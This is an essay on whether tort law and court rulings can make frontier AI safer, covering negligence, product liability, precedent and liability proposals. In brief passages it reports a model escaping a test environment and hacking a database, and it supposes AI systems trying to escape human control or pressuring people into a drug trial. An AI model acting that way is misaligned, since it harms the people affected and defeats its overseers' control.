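# Case Law and the Pace of AI: Can Court Decisions Guide the Safety of Frontier Systems?

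## How court cases make rules and what counts as a safety signal

Case law is the set of rules that judges build up by deciding individual disputes. In common law countries, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and most of Canada, a judge's answer to a legal question gives later judges a reason, and sometimes a duty, to answer it the same way. Judges developed much of the law on injuries this way. That law is mainly tort law, which lets injured people sue over civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) that American tort law is largely state law and mostly made by judges, although legislatures have increasingly stepped in.

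People now bring tort claims against the makers of AI chatbots, which raises the question of whether case law can help make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, safer. Developers replace these models within months, but courts can take years to form a rule. Whether the rule is still useful by then depends on how a lawsuit turns an injury into a rule and what information comes out during the case.

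Courts are one way to make a risky activity safer, and regulation is another. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before or while people use its system, whether or not the system has hurt anyone, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who haven't crashed. Ex post adjudication begins after a harm, when a court or tribunal decides who is legally responsible. In practice the two overlap. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, while compliance with the statute does not normally protect a company from being sued.

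### From the injury to the complaint

Suppose Daniel, who lives in Florida, takes tablets for epilepsy and dislikes how they affect his memory. He discusses this with a general-purpose chatbot for three weeks. At first the chatbot refers him to his neurologist, but as the conversation gets longer it becomes more accommodating, and eventually it endorses his plan to stop taking the tablets. He stops, has a seizure on a staircase and breaks his back. Nobody outside the company could know the cause, which is that a safeguard blocks dangerous medical advice in short conversations but weakens in long ones. A document stating that cause would be a safety signal, meaning information about a harm and its cause that a developer could use to make a current or future system safer.

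So far no such document is public, and somebody must first connect the fall with the chatbot. That connection is easy to miss. Daniel's doctors see a patient who skipped his tablets, which is common. In a real case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son. The complaint says the boy's therapist didn't know he used a chatbot and attributed his troubles to social media. The victim has even less to go on in an example from Van der Merwe and his co-authors, where a thief steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

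Daniel's sister reads the chat log, and he hires a lawyer. The lawyer files a complaint, which opens a civil case by stating the injury, how the defendant caused it and what the plaintiff wants. Because Daniel and the developer are residents of different states and he claims more than $75,000, he can sue in federal court. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, anyone can then read the complaint through PACER, the federal courts' online record system. That includes engineers at the developer and its rivals.

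A complaint is not binding and gives only one side's account. When the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death, the company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused the death, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). An engineer with only the complaint would not know which account to base design decisions on.

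### Negligence and product liability

A complaint has to allege a wrong that the law recognises. Daniel's lawyer alleges two.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. Daniel must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. To prove causation, he must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the developer could have foreseen the injury. Breach concerns the developer's engineering decisions. In judging whether these were reasonable, courts weigh the likelihood of the harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions, according to Fathom, an AI policy organisation. The American judge Learned Hand put this as an inequality in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability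 of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a check on long conversations would cost $200,000, and leaving it out creates a one in ten chance of a $5 million injury, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer should have paid for the check. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and juries mostly reason about the same trade-off in words.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. Daniel would need to show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused his injury. The two kinds of defect that matter most for software are design defects and failures to warn of a danger. California has two tests for design defects, which SCOCAblog explains in *The platform is the product*. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits,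 given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. According to the law firm K&L Gates in *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs in AI cases plead weak guardrails and missing safety features as design defects and undisclosed limitations as failures to warn, but bring complaints about testing and monitoring under negligence.

Before product liability can apply to a chatbot, a court must decide whether the chatbot is a "product". Many courts used to limit the term to tangible things, and held that software was a service or a means of conveying ideas. Some now accept that an app, or certain functions of it, can be a product, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

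### From the motion to dismiss to the verdict

The developer usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. OpenAI filed one in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on such a motion is an interim ruling, meaning one made before final judgment. It is public and governs only the case at hand.

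In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on a motion to dismiss. The court treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. It found that the complaint adequately alleged a duty, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The defendants argued that free-speech law protects a chatbot's output, but the court was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech at that stage. The court had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, observes that it could not consider any evidence of what Google had done to correct the problems its employees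 raised in 2021. Developers can therefore learn from a ruling on a motion to dismiss which kinds of design choice may lead to liability, but not whether a particular safeguard failed.

If Daniel's claim survives, the case enters discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and data and lawyers question witnesses under oath. His lawyers find an internal test report showing that the safeguard weakens after about two hundred messages. This is the most useful document in the case for improving safety, but the public cannot see it. Journalists have no right to attend the questioning, and the material the parties exchange is not part of the trial record. Some of it becomes public later, when a party attaches it to a motion or introduces it at trial. Otherwise the report stays private, and a rival company whose safeguard has the same weakness cannot learn from it.

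Most civil cases end before trial, by a judge's decision or by a settlement whose terms often stay private. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that lawsuits over health-related AI, including chatbots, had not yet produced findings on the merits, so from this point Daniel's case goes further than the real cases it resembles.

At trial, the parties present evidence in open court, and a jury of six to twelve people decides whether the developer is responsible and how much it must pay. U.S. Courts explains in *Civil Cases* that the standard is whether Daniel's case is more likely true than not. If he wins, the developer must pay him, but the verdict binds only the parties. A competitor with an identical safeguard has no new obligation, and a second jury could hear much the same evidence about that competitor and reach the opposite result. An ordinary verdict also doesn't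 include reasons, and the jurors may agree that the developer did too little but disagree about what would have been enough.

### Whom a ruling binds

The developer appeals. A court of appeals reviews the trial record, mainly for legal error, and hears no witnesses or new evidence. The judges consider the model that Daniel used, even if the developer has released others since. They usually explain their decision in a written opinion, which the court posts online. This opinion is the first thing to come out of the case that can bind people who had no part in it.

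Whether other courts must follow a ruling depends on which court issued it. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts either must follow (binding) or may follow if its reasoning convinces them (persuasive). *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, gives the basic rule that a court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory. Federal district courts, where trials take place, are the lowest level, so their decisions bind no other court. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. The *Garcia* ruling is therefore only persuasive, despite the attention it has had.

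Social media litigation in California shows how this affects a company trying to work out its obligations. In March 2026 a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The jury never considered product liability, because the judge had held that social media platforms are services. Another California trial court, in *Neville v. Snap*, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let product claims against Snapchat go ahead. Neither judge had to follow the other. The *K.G.M.* verdict is not binding precedent, but it does influence what the parties in the thousands of similar pending suits expect, and in that sense SCOCAblog is fair to call it a significant precedent.

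An appeals court can also block a route to liability. One in California refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

Daniel's appeal goes to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. If he wins there, federal trial judges in Florida must follow the ruling when the same point of Florida law comes up. Florida's state courts don't have to follow it, because they form a separate system and the Florida Supreme Court has final authority over Florida tort law. A judge in Ohio, applying Ohio law, may find the opinion persuasive or ignore it. Precedent is settled only after appeal courts have confirmed the rule, so that lawyers can predict how the next case will go. Even then, a question settled in one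 state may still be open in another.

### Feedback that arrives late

For a developer, this process is a feedback loop. A system causes harm, the people who control it learn about the harm, and they adjust the system. This always takes time, and how well the loop works depends on how that delay compares with the speed at which the system itself changes. Someone who turns a shower tap and feels the difference ten seconds later can still find a comfortable temperature if the temperature of the water supply is steady. If it changes every five seconds, each adjustment responds to a temperature that is already out of date.

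A correction helps only if it arrives while what it corrects, or something like it, is still in use. Suppose each new model inherits the weak safeguard from its predecessor with probability r. The chance that the weakness survives n replacements is then rⁿ. With r at 0.9 and five replacements, that is about 59 percent, and a ruling on Daniel's case would probably still have something to correct. With r at 0.5, it is about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and real flaws do not have a fixed, independent chance of surviving each replacement, since a company may keep one design for years and then suddenly drop it. But a slow signal about a lasting feature, such as a missing age check, can be more useful than a quick signal about a quirk of one model.

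Fathom argues that the field will have changed so much by the time a case reaches a courtroom that companies will probably learn nothing from the outcome about what reasonable care should be. This argument assumes a low r or a very high n in the formula, and either assumption could be wrong for a given kind of flaw.

### Five tests for a safety signal

Safety signals also come from sources other than lawsuits, and those sources have weaknesses too. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026) notes that much of what we know about how people interact with these chatbots comes from short-term studies or the companies' own disclosures. We can compare the sources using five tests.

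| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Delay | How much time passes between the harm and the signal? |
| Coverage | What share of harms produces a signal at all? |
| Content | Does the signal show what went wrong, and what would have sufficed to prevent it? |
| Transfer | Does the signal apply to later models? |
| Consequence | Must anyone act on it? |

Delay is measured from the injury rather than the filing of the suit, so it includes the months when nobody suspects the chatbot. Coverage, the share of harms that lead to lawsuits, is the hardest to measure. Lawsuits can be counted, but the total number of harms is unknown because some were never traced to an AI system.

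The legal theory affects the content of the signal. A negligence verdict can establish that Daniel's developer did too little without establishing how much would have been enough. A design-defect claim under the risk-benefit test raises the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative, so the trial is more likely to put a specific fix on the record, perhaps a safeguard that re-checks the whole conversation every fifty messages. Transfer depends on how broadly the court frames its reasoning. A holding about safeguards in long conversations can apply to a successor model, but a finding about one reply on one evening probably cannot.

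The consequence of a ruling depends on the remedy. Damages are the usual remedy in tort, and the developer could pay them to Daniel and change nothing, though the prospect of paying the next plaintiff gives it a reason to change. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing a specific thing, would require the developer to repair the safeguard or withdraw the feature.

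## The argument that courts act too late for frontier AI

The simplest argument against relying on courts is that their judgments arrive after the technology has moved on. Some judges agree. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court assessing six-year-old business conduct remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". It expected companies, products and markets to change dramatically before a court could rule on liability.

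Gary Marchant and other legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster and faster while the institutions that oversee it keep their old pace or slow down. They have used it for many technologies, and Marchant applies it to AI in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. Courts are slow partly by design, because judges follow precedent to keep the law predictable. For AI, Marchant prefers soft law, such as industry standards and codes of conduct that courts don't directly enforce, though he admits it is far from perfect.

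The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he observed that people can steer a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". By then people and companies have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review). Courts always act at this late stage, because they cannot award damages until someone has been injured. By the time Daniel wins his appeal, clinics may have built services on the chatbot that gave him bad advice.

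Regulators face the early half of the dilemma, so the dilemma is not in itself a reason to prefer them. It also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars in America, where millions of dirty ones were on the road before governments acted, but the clean-up worked because pollution was a familiar kind of risk. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. It finds control hardest where the causes of harm are new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, and where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. Daniel's chatbot meets all three conditions. A safeguard that weakens over a long conversation is a new kind of fault, the chatbot hurts people only through what they decide to do, and the same model also writes software and plans holidays.

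Collingridge himself advised keeping decisions correctable. A developer can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, so even a late ruling may do some good. But a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Courts could also fail for reasons other than delay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when society should control a risk through lawsuits and when through safety rules. His answer depends on four conditions, none of which concerns speed: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that lawsuits are appropriate for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

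Frontier AI developers understand their models better than officials do, but they may still know too little to choose the right precautions. One argument for relying on courts is that officials may demand the wrong precautions when a company understands its product better than they do, so it makes sense to charge the company for any harm and let it choose its own. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that frontier developers employ most of the leading experts, and that many of the outside organisations that test their models were founded by former employees and depend on the companies for access. But he also points out that nobody yet understands well how a model might evade human control.

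The ability to pay depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a developer with assets A causes a loss L, and the chance that a victim sues and wins is s. For each dollar of harm, the developer can then expect to pay

s × min(1, A/L)

dollars. A frontier developer can easily afford Daniel's $5 million, so only s matters in his case. If half the people in his position never connect their injury with the chatbot, and the rest all win, the developer pays 50 cents per dollar of harm. If a disaster costs forty times what the developer owns, it pays at most 2.5 cents, even if every victim wins.

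Several features of AI make suits less likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that claimants are at a lasting disadvantage because AI systems are opaque and because several companies, sometimes in different countries, often contribute to one product. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but did not go ahead. Even that dispute, with one victim and one false statement, raised questions about which country's courts could hear the case and which country's laws applied.

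The cost of running the system includes lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the courts' expenses, as Shavell sets out in a later survey. Lawsuits can cost less than inspections when accidents are rare, since nobody pays for a trial until someone gets hurt, while inspectors have to check careful companies along with careless ones. This advantage is weaker for frontier AI because only a handful of companies develop the models, so inspecting all of them would be a much smaller job than inspecting every driver, for example.

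Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using liability and safety regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack information, and lawsuits deter too little because some injurers escape suit or can't pay.

### Why better negligence law would still fall short

Ramakrishnan reaches a conclusion close to Shavell's, although most of his article defends negligence law. Many scholars want to replace negligence with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. He objects that strict liability would discourage useful releases because it ignores the large benefits that frontier models bring to people who never pay the developer. Product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so unlike negligence, it would miss a model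 that causes harm while a company is using it internally or after thieves steal it.

He also wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to purely financial or emotional injuries, which negligence law now seldom covers. At present, a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent may have no claim. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the behaviour is bad enough, as when a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. Even with these changes, he argues, relying on liability alone would be "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

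Liability can perversely discourage testing. Suppose the developer of Daniel's chatbot is deciding whether to test its safeguard in long conversations. A report of a weakness would help Daniel prove that the chatbot caused his injury. It would also show that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages, meant to punish the company rather than compensate him. The company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation, but that regulators give makers of cars and chemicals a reason to test anyway. Frontier developers face much weaker oversight, although California and New York now require them to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents.

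Testing can also protect a company in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI said in its defense that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, while the family alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A developer without tests would have found it harder to answer that allegation. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore probably weakest for dangers that a jury would expect any careful company to check, and stronger for dangers that nobody outside the company has thought of. Ramakrishnan most wants developers to investigate the second kind.

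Strict liability would not solve this problem, and could make it worse. If criminals use an AI model in a cyberattack and the model runs on the developer's servers, the logs may contain evidence that it was involved. If the developer has published the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. The developer therefore gains from publishing the weights under both strict liability and negligence, because the model is then harder to trace. But under negligence, it must at least worry that a jury will consider the release itself careless.

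Another problem is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

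In his second example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of this table follow from his figures if liability is strict and the company cares only about its expected costs.

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Cost plus the company's expected loss | Cost plus society's expected loss |
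|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the company a reason to do more, because a careful company may escape liability. This is right for the advanced programme. If a jury would accept it as reasonable care, the company's total cost falls to $50 million, less than its total cost under the basic programme. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million, and the company's expected loss is only $100 million even if it does nothing. On these figures, no rule that puts only the company's assets at risk would make the comprehensive programme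 worth buying.

A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless while it waits for the judgment. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion. A cautious year would earn it another $1 billion, which wouldn't save it from bankruptcy. If it rushes out an undertested model instead, it has a one in ten chance of earning $30 billion, and otherwise causes a second disaster. Its owners have little to lose from the second disaster because they already expect to lose the company over the first. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law reduces this temptation, since the developer might still win its case and reckless behaviour could turn the jury against it. He still worries because developers are already racing to build more capable systems, and one in financial trouble might race faster.

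### Four remedies and a change of mind

Ramakrishnan suggests four laws that legislatures could pass to reduce these problems:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, its officers and directors would be personally liable if the company had not hired such outsiders.
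- The company and its leaders would face penalties if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

He thinks these laws are worth considering but doubts they would be enough, because exposure to liability itself creates the bad incentives. The proposals themselves support his doubt. All four depend on a court first finding the developer liable, so a company that hides an incident well enough may never face the penalty for hiding it. Extra damages don't deter a company that expects to go bankrupt. Personal liability would reach executives whom bankruptcy otherwise protects, but none of them could pay for a $200 billion disaster either.

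He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. Liability would remain as a backstop because companies may come to influence their regulators, and regulators may lack expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study liability insurance, hold a broadly similar view.

This reverses the position Ramakrishnan took in a 2024 Wall Street Journal article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued then that detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says that the understanding is still poor but the capabilities are appearing. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in July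 another of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked a different company's database. He changed his mind because the possible harms had become larger, though the courts were no slower than in 2024.

### The objection that courts act too early

Other critics worry that courts will decide too soon. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that it may be premature to rely heavily on tort law while society is still forming its norms about AI. Negligence depends on such norms. A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but there is little settled practice for how often a chatbot should re-check a long conversation. A judge who must answer that in Daniel's case may be setting the norm rather than applying it. Frazier fears that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend.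 He has similar doubts about state legislatures and attorneys general, and wants Congress to set uniform rules.

Ramakrishnan partly answers the concern about courts' expertise by comparing AI developers to carmakers. Courts decide cases about car design by looking at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they can judge AI developers the same way without understanding the inside of a model. He concedes that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many qualified people have friends or shares in the companies. The judge would then get a poorer explanation of the evidence, even if the evidence itself is good.

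Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that judges, juries and legal scholars built America's strict liability system largely without votes by legislatures or the public. He writes that AI developers could respond to a bad ruling only by asking for a new law. He compares the results to a casino because a few lucky litigants win large sums. He would rather protect developers from suits if they meet agreed standards, or let companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A reader commented on his essay that contracts do little for bystanders, who never agreed to them. Ball allows that a contract could provide for bystanders, and he doesn't offer contracts as an answer to catastrophes. He thinks liability is a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs.

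### If courts could rule overnight

Suppose a court could issue its final judgment, after any appeals, the day after Daniel files his complaint. The pacing problem would disappear, because the ruling would concern a model that people still use. Most of the danger that a doomed company gambles while it waits would disappear too, although the company could still gamble during the months when it alone knew what it had done. Collingridge's dilemma would shrink but not disappear, because the court would still have to wait for an injury, and people may depend on a technology long before it injures anyone.

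The other arguments would still apply if courts were faster. A fast court couldn't collect $200 billion from a company that has $5 billion, or hear a case that nobody brings. Developers would have the same reasons to avoid creating evidence against themselves. Ball would still object that nobody voted for the rules, and Frazier would have more reason to worry, because courts would lock in norms even earlier. Someone can consistently think that a ruling comes too late for the model that hurt Daniel and too early to define reasonable care for its successors. Faster courts would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

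How much delay matters therefore depends on the harm. For a catastrophe, even an immediate judgment would leave most of the loss unpaid. The developer Daniel sued can afford to pay him, and his sister found the chat log. In a case like his, delay matters mainly because the ruling may come too late to protect the next user.

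## The argument for letting courts adapt case by case

The case for the courts starts with the duty of reasonable care that Daniel's developer owed its users from the day it released the chatbot, before anyone sued. Its lawyers could have guessed that a jury would dislike a safeguard that wears off after two hundred messages. If so, a late ruling matters less than the pacing problem suggests, because companies can follow that duty before a judge applies it to chatbots.

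### Old rules for new machines

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that tort, contract and property law already cover most of the harm AI can do, because these laws concern how people treat each other, whatever the tools involved. Anat Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) and Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) also defend using existing tort doctrines to deal with AI.

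One of Dickinson's examples is the passenger elevator, which frightened people in the nineteenth century. American courts treated it like any other hazard. Whoever built or ran an elevator had to take adequate care, and couldn't escape liability just by following industry practice. Legislatures meanwhile passed narrow rules, some of which now look silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

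The history is less one-sided than this suggests. Dickinson's own footnotes mention early statutes that sensibly required safety clutches and automatic doors. They also mention an 1895 Wisconsin ruling that rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court dropped the contract requirement in 1916, and other states followed over several decades. Until then, general legal principles did little for many people injured by badly made machines.

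Defamation is an easier case. A company is liable if it is at fault for publishing a false and damaging statement, even if nobody meant to write it. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a phone book that garbled a repair shop's slogan into something obscene. When a chatbot makes a false statement, a court can likewise ask whether the developer designed the system carelessly or left the falsehood in place after learning of it.

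Physical injuries are harder because it may be impossible to tell which part of a neural network failed. Dickinson says a court could leave the loss with the victim, impose strict liability, or infer carelessness from the accident itself, a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur. In 2013, a federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify a specific software bug.

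He also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that would treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose human advisers answer 80 percent of questions about medicines and cause 10 injuries per million answers, while chatbots answer the rest and cause 5 per million. If the weights are shares of the work, the average is 9, and a chatbot that causes 8 injuries per million meets the standard. Once chatbots answer 80 percent of the questions, the average falls to 6, and the same chatbot fails the stricter standard even though no one has amended a law.

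Dickinson thinks several of these options could work and doesn't choose among them. They range from no liability to strict liability, which makes it hard for a developer to plan. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that courts choose by asking what kind of risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Under this test, courts could gradually make businesses pay for some physical injuries regardless of fault, but not for losses from AI financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once and nobody can insure against it.

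### Waiting for the facts

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are harder to write because lawmakers must work out the details in advance, whereas standards are harder to apply because someone must work out the details in each case. Dickinson argues that standards suit a fast-changing technology better, since details set in advance will be out of date by the time they are applied.

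Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give an example of a rule they expect to age badly. Bills in California and New York imposed certain requirements on developers who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The sponsors meant to cover only the largest models, but many more will cross the same threshold as computing power grows, and it may be a poor measure of danger anyway. The court in Daniel's case doesn't need a threshold, because it only has to decide whether this developer's safeguard was good enough.

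Earlier in 2025, Frazier worried that courts would set norms for AI too soon. He can hold both views only if courts move slowly, and he and Dickinson say that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake. But if courts move slowly enough to satisfy him, users like Daniel will be unprotected for longer.

Lawsuits can also help regulators write better rules. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, explains how, using the American system for medical products as her model. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices before sale, when it has limited information about how they will perform. Patients later injured by a device can sue, and their lawyers bring out information about how it fails in practice, which the agency can use to revise its requirements. Sharkey thinks this matters most during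 the transition to a system that monitors AI devices after they go on sale.

Car recalls provide some evidence for this. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, published in 2016, which found that private lawyers' investigations had directly helped start recalls. In Daniel's case, a regulator that saw the internal test report could tell every developer, including competitors that the verdict doesn't bind, to test its safeguards in long conversations. The report would first have to become public or reach the regulator some other way. The regulator would also need powers over chatbots like those the car safety agency has over cars, and the United States has not set up such a regulator.

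The plaintiff's lawyers also need a reason to look for the report. Ramakrishnan points out that they have less reason to investigate a company's internal decisions if they can win without proving carelessness. Strict liability could therefore help Daniel recover his losses but produce less information for everyone else.

### Expected liability and the price of a disaster

A company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before it loses one. Delay weakens the threat but doesn't remove it. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a $50 million judgment five years from now costs the same as about $34 million today. Whether the company can tell that it would lose matters more than the delay, and its lawyers may disagree about that while the law is unsettled.

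Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, builds a proposal on expected liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He wants strict liability for developers of frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, whom the law already holds strictly liable.

Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have released the model at all. But nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still take a large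 risk. Under strict liability, it would also have to consider delaying the release.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that this works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to estimate the risk before it can decide how strict a safety rule should be, but a liability law can leave that estimate to the companies, which will pay if they get it wrong.

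Strict liability alone can't deal with a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 plaintiffs, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

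Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury halves that risk, EP is 1, and if it cuts that risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, CP / CT is 1/100, and EP / EA is 1 because all the injuries are alike. If the same system had misquoted a price to a customer, the customer would receive little extra, because fixing that mistake would hardly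 make a disaster less likely.

The proposal could solve the problem of the company in Ramakrishnan's example, which has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion disaster. When the company pays only after the disaster, it buys the basic safety programme. But if one smaller accident is certain to come first, whichever programme it buys, a jury could then charge it for the risk it took. It would owe 2 percent of $200 billion, or $4 billion, with no safety programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. Including programme costs, but leaving aside what it could still lose in the disaster, the totals for its four options are $4 billion, $2.01 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million. These equal society's totals, so the company now chooses the comprehensive programme.

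The main objection is that the smaller accident may never happen. If only one release in a hundred causes such an accident, the award has to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. The formula accounts for this, because CT falls by the same factor. But the company would then owe $400 billion with no safety programme and $20 billion with the comprehensive one, and it can pay at most $5 billion. Punitive damages therefore add $50 million to its expected costs whichever programme it buys, so it goes back to buying the basic programme.

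Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With 10 warnings, they can cover only ten times that loss. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would put the two limits at $10 trillion and $100 billion. Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with little in between. Weil replied that some systems might try to escape human control and fail, or might pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether they were caught. He said the number of warnings was uncertain, and also worried that companies might eliminate small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one.

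Courts are unlikely to adopt the proposal themselves. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The drug trial plaintiffs would receive 200 times their actual losses, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The comparison with dynamite may not last either. Ramakrishnan notes that under the most recent Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and many companies may soon be able to build powerful models.

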